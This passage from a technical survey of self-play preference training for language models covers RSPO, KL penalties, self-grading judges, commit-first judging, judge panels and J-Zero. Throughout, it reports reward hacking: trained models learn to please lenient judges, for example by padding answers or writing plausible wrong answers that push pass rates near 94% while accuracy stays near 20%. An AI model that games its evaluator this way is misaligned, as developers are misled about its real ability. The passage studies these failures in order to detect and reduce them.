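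*S-SPPO* (2026) traces SPPO's instability to a more specific fault: the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing. The model then learns from noise, and its outputs become less varied. *S-SPPO* adjusts the judge's preferences according to how similar two answers are in meaning, and also keeps the model's internal representations of different answers apart. The resulting model's win rate was 47.5% with length control and 52.2% without it, so length still accounted for some of its success.

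*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that game-playing agents also improved at first and then got worse as rounds of self-play continued.

### RSPO: adding the reference model back

Tang and colleagues' own method, RSPO (regularized self-play policy optimization), keeps SPPO's loss and adds one term:

average of ( log[new(y)/old(y)] − η(win(y) − ½) )² + λ × R(new, reference)

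R is any measure of distance from the reference model, and λ now sets its weight. Nash-MD works only with reverse KL, the ordinary KL divergence. RSPO can also use forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the new model's.

Reverse and forward KL penalize different changes. Suppose a habit appears in 0.1% of the reference model's answers and training raises that to 10%. Reverse KL is then 0.37 and forward KL is 0.10. If training cuts a habit from 10% to 0.1%, the two values swap. Reverse KL is therefore better at limiting the spread of a rare trick, while forward KL is better at preventing the loss of a habit the reference model already had.

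These are the results after three rounds, with PairRM as the training judge throughout:

| Starting model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SPPO | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Mistral 7B | RSPO, forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 2,286 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPPO | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| Llama 3 8B | RSPO, reverse KL | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Llama 3 8B | RSPO, forward KL | 36.6% | 1,948 |
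| Gemma 2 2B | SPPO | 50.5% | 2,471 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RSPO, reverse KL | 51.8% | 2,443 |

The best version of RSPO beat SPPO on all three models, although it was behind on each at the end of the first round. It also produced more varied answers. On Mistral, a measure of overlap between 16 answers to the same prompt fell from 0.747 to 0.691 over three rounds with reverse KL, while with SPPO it rose from 0.751 to 0.758.

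Why RSPO works is less clear. If the penalty helped by stopping the model from exploiting PairRM, the unpenalized model should do better by PairRM's judgment and worse by other judges'. But PairRM also preferred the RSPO model, in 57% of comparisons with SPPO. The penalty was added to prevent exploitation, but it seems to have helped the model satisfy the training judge, perhaps by making the updates steadier.

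The answer lengths are also puzzling. The untrained Mistral model, which is the reference, averages 1,676 characters, so a stronger pull towards it should shorten the answers. Forward KL did shorten them, but with reverse KL they became longer as the penalty increased, and on Llama they ended up 21% longer than SPPO's.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Tang and colleagues tried several distance measures at several strengths for RSPO, but ran SPPO with its default settings. The choice of settings matters, since reducing the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the Mistral result from 35.4% to 32.2%. On ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training, the gap nearly disappears (0.719 for RSPO and 0.716 for SPPO). RSPO takes little extra work to add and is probably worth trying, but these results don't establish that it prevents reward hacking.

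### Does the latest policy settle down?

Without a reference model, the policies produced by learning rules of this kind can circle an equilibrium that only their average approaches. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can stop the circling by pulling the policy inwards. For RSPO, Tang and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game. They also prove that the bound on its KL distance from that equilibrium is multiplied by 1/(1 + ητ) each round, where τ is the strength of the penalty.

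The proof needs three main conditions:

- The distance measure must curve at least as strongly as entropy does. Reverse KL meets this condition and forward KL alone does not, although a combination of the two can.
- The step size η must be no larger than τ.
- Answers sampled from the old policy must be a good stand-in for answers from the new one.

The proof also assumes that training can freely set the probability of every possible answer, which is not how a neural network works. And convergence may be slow. With η = τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 70 rounds to halve, but the main experiments compare models after three rounds, so the theorem can't explain those results.

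*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies controlled by a limited set of parameters, which is closer to real training. It proves that a simple self-play method, equivalent to an online version of IPO, converges with high probability, but the analysis suggests the method could be unstable. The proposed fix, Nash Prox, solves a series of penalized games, much as COMAL does.

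Another approach is to predict the opponent's next move. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses this idea to improve on the standard self-play update's bound on the duality gap.

Noise is another obstacle, because a few sampled answers give only a rough estimate of a win rate. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) compares algorithms by how noise affects them and by whether their guarantees cover the final policy or only the average policy. In the best case it lists, noise adds a fixed error proportional to its variance, so the latest policy would stay near the equilibrium without reaching it.

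Theoretical results give some sense of how hard the general problem is. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) studies players who observe only the payoff of the move they made. The error shrinks over T rounds at the rate given in the title, so halving it takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. An earlier result for simple matrix games had a rate of T^(−1/8), at which halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds.

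Researchers have trained language models with RSPO, Nash Prox and COMAL, but these experiments measure win rates and can't show convergence, because nobody can compute the equilibrium over all possible texts. Direct evidence of convergence comes from games small enough to solve, such as COMAL's three-answer ring. Tang and colleagues use a toy problem with one number per player to illustrate the value of a reference. After 20 rounds of training under a wrong preference, the policy penalized for moving away from the reference ends up closer to the true equilibrium than the unpenalized one. However, they placed the starting point and the wrong equilibrium on opposite sides of the true one, so a pull back towards the start was bound to help.

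Some methods don't use a fixed reference. *Language Alignment via Nash-learning and Adaptive feedback* (Azarafrooz and Faal, 2024) has two copies of a model judge each other's answers. Azarafrooz and Faal argue that the copies' shared origin already keeps them from behaving too strangely, and they claim convergence only on average. After training on 3,000 prompts, the length-controlled win rate of a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model rose from 20.8% to 22.5%, with standard errors of about 1.2 points each. The win rates of two other models hardly changed, so these results are weak evidence that a reference is unnecessary.

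### Where a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can only keep a model close to the reference, so it can't correct a fault the reference already has. If the reference model in the padding example padded half its answers instead of one in a hundred, the penalized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 would be 95% padded answers rather than 17%. Even an infinitely strong penalty would leave padding at 50%, and the penalty would also counteract any training meant to remove the habit.

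Replacing the reference with the current model every few rounds lets the model keep improving, but it also removes the limit on total drift. Tang and colleagues note that one method of this kind, Magnetic Preference Optimization, in effect follows the same unpenalized rule as SPPO.

KL divergence may also be the wrong measure of distance. The bound by Hosseini and colleagues depends on coverage, which for a given policy equals one plus the chi-square divergence. If a model always pads its answers and the reference pads one in a hundred, KL divergence is 4.6 and chi-square divergence is 99, so a chi-square penalty grows far more when a rare habit takes over. But in the only direct comparison covered here, by Tang and colleagues on Mistral, the chi-square penalty gave a length-controlled win rate of 30.0%, compared with 34.2% for reverse KL.

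Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They found that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference.

A policy can raise its average reward by making answers with extreme rewards slightly less rare. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one in a hundred, and otherwise copies the reference, gains about 20 points of average reward for a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that instead raises the share of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 gains just as much for a divergence of only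 0.00015. Its other answers are unchanged, so if the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward, average quality hardly changes. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^−t, gaining about 10 points this way requires a divergence of about 10, however extreme the target.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. For example, a judge that overrates padding makes larger errors on worse answers.

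They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. A search for strings that one of the models overrates found only modest scores. Using the best string in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 but produce a very large KL divergence of 13.35. Both reward models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

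The heavy-tail argument concerns systems that train on a reward model's raw score. It does not apply directly to Nash learning, SPPO or RSPO, because a win rate can't exceed 1. Bounding the score of each answer removes the problem, but bounding only the average score does not. Kwa and colleagues show that if the average passes through a function that levels off, the best strategy is again to collect a few extreme rewards and otherwise stay close to the reference model. Bounded scores still allow ordinary exploitation, as the padding example shows.

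### SPAG: learning only from wins

An older case of drift came from how training treated defeats. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had a model play the word game Adversarial Taboo against itself. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it unknowingly, while the defender tries to guess it. A simple check for the word decides who won, so the game needs no learned judge.

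Their first version learned from both wins and losses. They found that negative advantages, which make a losing player's sentences less likely, could destabilize training and damage the model's general language ability. They did not publish measurements of the damage or trace its cause. One plausible explanation is that making a sentence less likely must make others more likely, and nothing in the game ensures that those others are good English.

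SPAG trains each role only on the games it won. It also adds a KL penalty to keep the model close to its previous version and mixes in ordinary instruction data. After three rounds, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 52.6 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 54.2 to 56.8 for Baichuan-2-13B. Both changes include the effect of an initial stage in which the models imitated GPT-4's games. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8, and about half of that loss came from the imitation stage.

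Training on lost games is not harmful in general, since GRPO also relies on negative advantages in every update. SPAG, however, collected a large batch of games with a frozen copy of the model and then trained on them for a full pass. As the model changed during that pass, more of the updates applied to sentences it might no longer write.

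## Scoring answers without an answer key

A program can check who won a game of Adversarial Taboo, but most of the answers people want from a language model need a judge, and the easiest judge to use is the model being trained. This works only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and continues to do so after training has changed what the answers look like.

### A model that grades itself

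Yuan and colleagues found some support for this assumption in 2024. They compared their model's grades with human rankings of replies in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Before the model trained on any grading examples, its grades matched the human preference between two replies 65.1% of the time. After it trained on 1,630 examples, the match rate was 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding training raised this to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although neither round added grading examples.

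But the replies in this test stayed the same throughout, and the model had not written them. Self-play needs a judge that can grade answers that training has selected because the judge scored them highly. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could happen in their system. When they compared replies to 50 prompts blind, they too preferred the later versions, as GPT-4 had. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same versions. The fall was small, and the training prompts contained little maths, but the benchmark doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

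A judge's scores can also depend heavily on the grading prompt. With a different five-point prompt, the untrained judge's agreement with people was 26.6% instead of 65.1%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts. Their scores changed from run to run. They also bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when judged one at a time. *No Free Labels* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that judges also struggle with maths, reasoning and code.

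*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a different reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If a round of training fits this reward exactly, the odds of the first answer over the second rise from 1.5 to 1.5², or 2.25, and the first answer's share rises to 69%, whether it is right or wrong. The guarantees are therefore useful for a model whose most likely answer is usually correct, but they don't address whether the model's verdicts are correct.

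### An audit with a hidden answer key

In the single-author paper *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), C. Zhou tested the assumption on answers shaped by self-play. Gozel has since tried the proposed remedy on other tasks in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026).

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and ran for two rounds on GSM8K:

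1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 1. It sees the question, the answer and any working, but not the correct answer. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a pass.
3. For each question, an answer that passed and an answer that failed form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the one that passed.

Separately, a program measures accuracy by checking the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the answer key. Neither the model nor the judge has access to the key, and the comparison never influences training. The judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus the accuracy.

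Averaged over three runs with different random seeds, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A developer watching only the training score would have thought the model had almost mastered the subject.

The starting numbers partly explain this. Accuracy was 20% and the judge passed 71.6% of answers, so even if it passed every correct answer, at most 28% of the answers that passed were correct. Many of the pairs in step 3 must therefore have compared two wrong answers, and the model can learn from such a pair only which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts.

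Zhou also ran a control in which the answer key supplied the reward and everything else stayed the same. The comparison suggests that the judge's reward, not DPO, inflated the pass rate. But accuracy did not improve in the control either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the score can rise without any learning, but we can infer little from it about how much learning a bad judge prevents, since two short rounds taught the model little even with a perfect judge.

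The low accuracy was also partly Zhou's choice. In the main experiment, the model had to answer without its usual step-by-step reasoning, in a fixed format with little space for working. When Zhou had the same model solve the problems as a judge, it got 93% of them right. The result therefore concerns a model that mostly fails at its task, which is unusual for this model on this benchmark but normal for any model on problems near the limit of its ability. On a subset of 128 questions, the gap after self-play varied little with model size, from 53 to 64 percentage points across models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

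Results were more mixed for Gemma 3 12B, which Zhou used as both player and judge in five runs. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise. The share of answers that hit the length limit went from 14% to between 40% and 44% in the three affected runs, but ended at 12% and 23% in the unaffected ones. A developer who ran only one seed could easily have concluded that the method was safe.

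### What a pass rate is made of

An answer can pass because it is right and the judge recognizes it, or because it is wrong and the judge is fooled. If *a* is the accuracy, *t* the true-positive rate (the share of right answers that pass) and *f* the false-positive rate, then

pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

In the run with seed 0, after self-play, the judge passed 96.5% of right answers and 90.6% of wrong ones, a gap of only about 6 percentage points. With accuracy at 20%, the overall pass rate comes to 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906, or about 0.92. Wrong answers account for 0.72 of that 0.92, so nearly four in five of the answers that passed were wrong.

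Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × (1 − *t*)

The last term can only reduce the gap, and *f* is at most 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. On seed 0, the limit was 80 points and the actual gap was about 72. For a model that gets 95% of its answers right, the limit is 5 points, however bad the judge is.

This makes the bound useful for deciding where to worry, but a small gap doesn't show that the judge is reliable. If the model answered 95% of questions correctly and the judge were the same as on seed 0, the gap would be 0.05 × 0.906 − 0.95 × 0.035, or just over 1 point. The judge would still pass nine in ten wrong answers, and the gap would grow again as soon as the developer moved the model to harder questions. The false-positive rate is therefore worth recording separately.

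### Bigger judges, other judges and panels

Replacing the self-judge with a model that has different weaknesses may not solve the problem. The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also fooled other models, even though training had used only the model's own verdicts. A Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters, three and a half times the size of the player, accepted 77% of the wrong answers. Training the Qwen player against a Llama judge from the start still left a gap of about 40 points. Wang and colleagues describe the training target in RLAIF, which replaces human graders with an AI judge, as a compressed copy of another model's approximation of human values, so switching judges may change the blind spots without removing them.

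Zhou also tried a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that passed an answer only if all three accepted it. On seed 0, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, compared with 57% for its strictest member alone. If the three had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 47%. Shared errors account for the gap between 47% and 55%, but most of the failure comes from the judges' individual leniency. Two of them each accepted more than 90% of wrong answers, so adding them to the panel would have filtered out few even if their errors had been independent.

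When the panel was used as the training reward, the share of the model's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73% over three runs, while the model's accuracy did not change. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

Zhou offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose every judge responds to one shared signal *s*, such as how plausible an answer looks. Judge *i* accepts a wrong answer with probability *q*ᵢ(*s*), which never falls as *s* rises, and the judges decide independently given *s*. Suppose also that the panel accepts whenever all the judges do, and that an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection (a monotone rule). Majority voting and unanimity both meet these conditions. The panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer is then at least the product of the individual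 chances. If training can make wrong answers plausible enough for each of three judges to accept them 95% of the time, even a panel that requires unanimity accepts them 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time.

Judges that rely on the same signal, such as polish, also make the same errors more often. Suppose half the wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the polished ones. Each judge then accepts 55% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were fully independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 17% of the time. If their errors are independent only within each kind of answer, all three accept 0.8% of the clumsy answers and 73% of the polished ones, or 37% of wrong answers overall.

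The argument depends on the judges sharing a signal, the plausibility of the answer. A judge that checked answers against something else would not accept one more readily just because it read well, and a panel that required unanimity would be hard to fool if it included one such judge. The measured correlations between the three judges' acceptances of wrong answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, so their errors overlapped considerably but were far from identical.

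Research on ordinary answers, not optimized through training to please a judge, also finds that panels provide less independent opinion than their size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten judges (five small open models, each with two prompts) had an error correlation of 0.206, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges because their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

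Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But independence is of limited use when the extra judges are often wrong, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

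In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) reports a similar shortfall for a panel of nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Smarter ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers to learn from. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

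### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's own judge prompt already told the model to solve the problem independently. A stronger version told it to recompute the answer before scoring and to reject it when uncertain, but after self-play the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers with this version.

Under the commit-first rule, the judge must write its own answer in a machine-readable form before making any comparison, and the candidate answer passes only if it matches. With this rule, the same Qwen3-4B judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate throughout. The sample had only 128 questions, so that rate represents a single accepted answer. But Zhou got almost the same rate on the full test set by hiding the candidate until the judge had finished. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers in one round and 1.0% in the next, and it passed 97% of right answers.

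The rule works because a judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is wrong in the same way. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on the same questions. For a judge that solves 93% of them, the limit is 7%. The recomputing judge's false-positive rate was ten times this limit, so it was not judging from an independent solution, regardless of its prompt.

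*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that grading without a key amounts to solving the problem again, at least when there is one right answer. Zhou's results suggest that ordinary judges don't always do this. The Qwen judge could solve nearly all the problems, but a plausible wrong answer could still sway it. The hypothesis fits the commit-first judge much better, because the matching rule makes its verdict depend on its own solution.

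Zhou also tested the rule as a training reward, repeating the self-play experiment over three seeds and passing an answer only if it matched one that the judge had produced without seeing it. None of about 380 wrong answers passed, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89% during training. The model's accuracy at maths again stayed flat.

With Gemma as the player and Qwen3-4B as the independent solver, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5% in all three of Zhou's runs. Two of those seeds had gone wrong under the ordinary judge. But the solver could reason and had 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning.

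A larger doubt is that the judge was much more able than the player. The judge could solve 93% of the problems because it could work through them, while the player got only 20% right because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning. In most self-play, the judge and player are the same model under the same conditions, so they are equally able. Both would then do well on easy questions, where the gap would be small under any judge, and struggle on hard ones, where the commit-first judge would have no reliable answer to compare with.

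### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Zhou's experiment with programming problems comes closer to that situation. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 recent problems, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. This imitates the pressure of training against that judge, though the experiment involved no training. Hidden tests checked whether the chosen program worked. As the number of solutions to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the judge–truth gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

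| Qwen3 judge | Gap with ordinary judging | Gap with commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

The rule made the smallest judge worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but left a 23-point gap, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. These results are probably more representative of difficult tasks than the near-perfect results on GSM8K.

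Gozel's follow-up used stronger models and found both outcomes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight small Python functions in each of twelve rounds, and the two best-scoring functions from each round became examples for the next. Half the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in a widely used evaluation package with its documented settings. Hidden tests measured whether the functions were correct.

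One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning function also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge gave it full marks and cited the faulty line as a reason. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 functions scored at least 0.8 while failing the hidden tests. When Gozel switched to commit-first judging, this number dropped to 0 in both runs.

On a task of reading durations from text, the same change made results worse. The number of wrong functions with high scores rose from 37 and 41 under the ordinary judge to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so functions with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final functions passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's solution, while the training score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 95.8%.

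Gozel proposes a quick test beforehand, in which the judge solves the tasks several times and its solutions are graded with hidden checks. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the later trouble with that task. It solved the interval task only once in three attempts, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly there. The judge's solution happened to be correct in the run for which Gozel recorded it, but with a success rate of one in three, another run could easily have locked in a wrong solution. The test is worth doing, though with more than three attempts per task.

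A more capable model isn't always the better judge. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and under ordinary judging it gave high scores to only 4 wrong functions out of 96.

Gozel's evidence comes from four small tasks. On two of them, the generator wrote correct code from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. Gozel's own preset rule for admitting tasks would have excluded all four. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges, but has published the tests and run records so that others can recompute the scores.

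Correlated errors can defeat the rule even if the judge is usually right. Suppose the player gets 100 questions wrong. A judge from an unrelated model family might fail on 10 of these and give the player's wrong answer on 2, so training would reward 2 errors. A copy of the player might fail on 60 and give the same wrong answer on 40, so training would reward 40 errors. It would also punish correct answers to all 60 questions the judge gets wrong. The rule would then be close to a self-consistency reward, which a model also gets for agreeing with itself. The judge's success rate on all questions can hide this problem, so a developer should measure it on the questions the player currently gets wrong.

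Few developers seem to use the rule so far. Gozel examined the default judge settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 where the rule could apply. None of them made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine had the judge work through the problem while it could see the candidate answer, much like the recomputing prompt that failed in Zhou's study. All nine derive from a single prompt, which Gozel traced through a typo they share.

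### Answers that no program can match

The commit-first rule only works when a program can compare the answers. Whole numbers are easy to compare and short code is manageable with good tests, but two good essays on the same subject will never match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit in advance to grading criteria or executable tests, but leaves this to future work.

Another option is to show the judge a reference answer from a person or a stronger model. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that models improved themselves more with such judges than with judges that saw no reference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval, about as well as with the reward model ArmoRM. However, AlpacaEval also relies on a model's preferences, so this is weaker evidence than a score against a hidden answer key.

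A reference answer can also mislead a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with a reference answer separated right from wrong answers with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.919, compared with 0.645 for a judge with neither a reference nor background knowledge. Part of this advantage was automatic, because the correct answers being judged repeated the reference. On summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, but it is plausible because a good summary may include a fact that the reference leaves out. A judge that used its own summary as the standard could make the same mistake.

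Some tasks have many correct answers but are easy to check. *RLSR* (2025) reports that models judging their own answers improved substantially on Countdown puzzles, which ask for a way to reach a target number from given numbers, and on integration problems. This seems to contradict Zhou, but a judge can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, and an integral by differentiating it, without finding a solution first. Requiring Countdown answers to match the judge's own would reject every other correct solution. Running the arithmetic in a program would be safer still. For tasks with no such check, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* proposes having two models argue against each other before the judge.

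## Training the judge too, or giving it a second debater

A frozen judge that grades well at the start of a run may grade badly by the end, because the solver's answers change during training. A developer can retrain the judge as the run goes on, or add a model that earns reward by exposing or exploiting mistakes, which gives the judge more to work with than a single answer. With either option, another model is learning in a system that was already hard to keep stable.

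### Why a fixed judge goes stale

A fixed judge can misjudge unfamiliar answers, but it can also become less useful even when it scores answers correctly. Once every answer to a question is good enough to earn nearly full marks, the scores barely help identify the best one.

GRPO makes this worse because it scales advantages by the spread of the scores. Suppose the judge gives four answers 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97. Two answers get an advantage of +1 and two get −1, exactly as if the scores had been 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. So when the judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones, the updates don't shrink, and they follow whatever trivial difference still affects the score, which may be length or tone.

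Wang and colleagues cite work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slowed over-optimization, although each round helped less than the one before. Self-play is supposed to avoid the expense of human feedback, so its developers want labels generated inside the loop, but these can easily be circular. If a judge gives a padded answer a 60% chance of beating a plain one and labels each pair by its own higher score, it marks the padded answer as better every time, and retraining on those labels pushes the 60% towards 100%. The solver learns to pad its answers, and no score in the system reveals the problem. Wang and colleagues report that in URPO, a system that trains one model as both policy and judge, purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge.

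### J-Zero: labels that come from the roles

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the circularity by using labels that don't depend on the judge's scores. Their system has a proposer, a solver and a judge. In each iteration, the proposer trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, the solver trains for 15 steps to score well on them, and the judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to tasks set aside for it.

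Half of those pairs compare the solver's answer with the proposer's own attempt at the same task. The solver's answer always counts as better, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other half, the proposer breaks the task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the proposer assembles the results. This assembled answer always counts as better than the solver's single-attempt answer. These pairs are meant to give the judge examples of answers that are better than the solver can yet produce directly, so that the judge's standard stays ahead of the solver.

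Neither rule is always right. Chu and colleagues used an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers in each pair, showing them in both orders and dropping ties. At iteration 1, it agreed with the rule favouring the solver's answer over the proposer's in 87.9% of comparisons, but with the rule favouring the assembled answer in only 21.1%. A weak solver apparently gets too many subtasks wrong for dividing the work to help. Since the two kinds of pair are equally common, about 54% of the first iteration's labels were right by this measure, barely better than chance.

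The solver's lead over the proposer then fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder and both struggled. The assembled answers won less than 50% of comparisons for three iterations, passed 50% at the fourth, and later won roughly 70 to 80%. The researchers conclude that one kind of label takes over as the other weakens. That is fair for the later iterations, but in the first three, most of the assembled-answer pairs used to train the judge had the wrong label. An easy precaution would be to check a small sample of these pairs with an outside judge and leave them out of training until the assembled answers pass 50%, although the run would then rely on some outside supervision.

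To see what the judge's training contributed, Chu and colleagues removed parts of it. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained without assembled answers | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Judge trained without solver–proposer pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

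With a frozen judge, the system still achieved about four-fifths of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. The two versions stayed close for three iterations, which would make sense if the judge's early labels were as poor as they appear. The frozen-judge version then levelled off, while the full system kept improving through the tenth iteration. R-Zero and G-Zero, another self-play system, peaked at the second iteration.

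Chu and colleagues think the plateau occurred because the solver had reached the frozen judge's ceiling, but one of their results fits this explanation badly. The open-ended score was 19.6 with a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge and only 16.4 with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge. If the judge's ability set the limit, the smaller judge should have done worse. The solver may have been exploiting the larger judge, or these scores may vary a lot between runs. Training the smaller judge also helped, raising the open-ended score to 22.3. Small differences deserve little weight, because other language models grade all three open-ended benchmarks and the researchers used the test scores to decide when to stop each method. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model, the whole system added only 0.35 points on open-ended tasks and 1.9 on checkable ones.

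J-Zero also depends more on human data than its name suggests. Its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that already contains a lot of information about preferences. J-Zero therefore shows that a loop can maintain and slightly improve a good judge, but not that it can create one, which Wang and colleagues doubt.

### How a role-based label can still spread a shortcut

The labels in J-Zero don't depend on the judge's current scores, but the solver does, because it was trained with them. A shared shortcut could therefore still arise indirectly.

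Suppose the judge slightly overrates padding. After some training, the solver pads 30% of its answers, while the proposer, which started as the same model, still pads 1%. Only the solver's answer is padded in about 30% of solver–proposer pairs, and only the proposer's in 0.7%. The labels always rank the solver's answer as better, so they favour padding in 98% of the pairs where only one answer is padded. They therefore strongly support a preference that began as the judge's own mistake. The assembled answers may counteract this, since the proposer writes their final text and has never been rewarded for padding, but nobody designed them for that purpose.

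Some evidence suggests that this did not happen, at least over ten iterations. Chu and colleagues tested every version of the judge on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs present the better answer plainly and the worse one in a more elaborate style. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. On easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, it fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%. A judge that was learning to reward polish would have become less accurate on the hard pairs and more accurate on the easy ones. But the test pairs were fixed and this solver did not write them, so the test could have missed a weakness specific to the solver's answers. Having people grade the answers that the final judge scores highest would be a useful check.

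### SPELL: a judge that learns from its own votes

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this kind and a way to limit it. SPELL trains one model to answer questions about long documents. As proposer, the model reads some of the documents and writes a question with a reference answer. As solver, it answers the question eight times with the full set of documents. As judge, it votes eight times on whether each answer means the same as the reference. A simple program also checks whether the reference appears word for word in the answer. The solver earns a reward of 1 for an answer if either the majority vote or the program accepts it.

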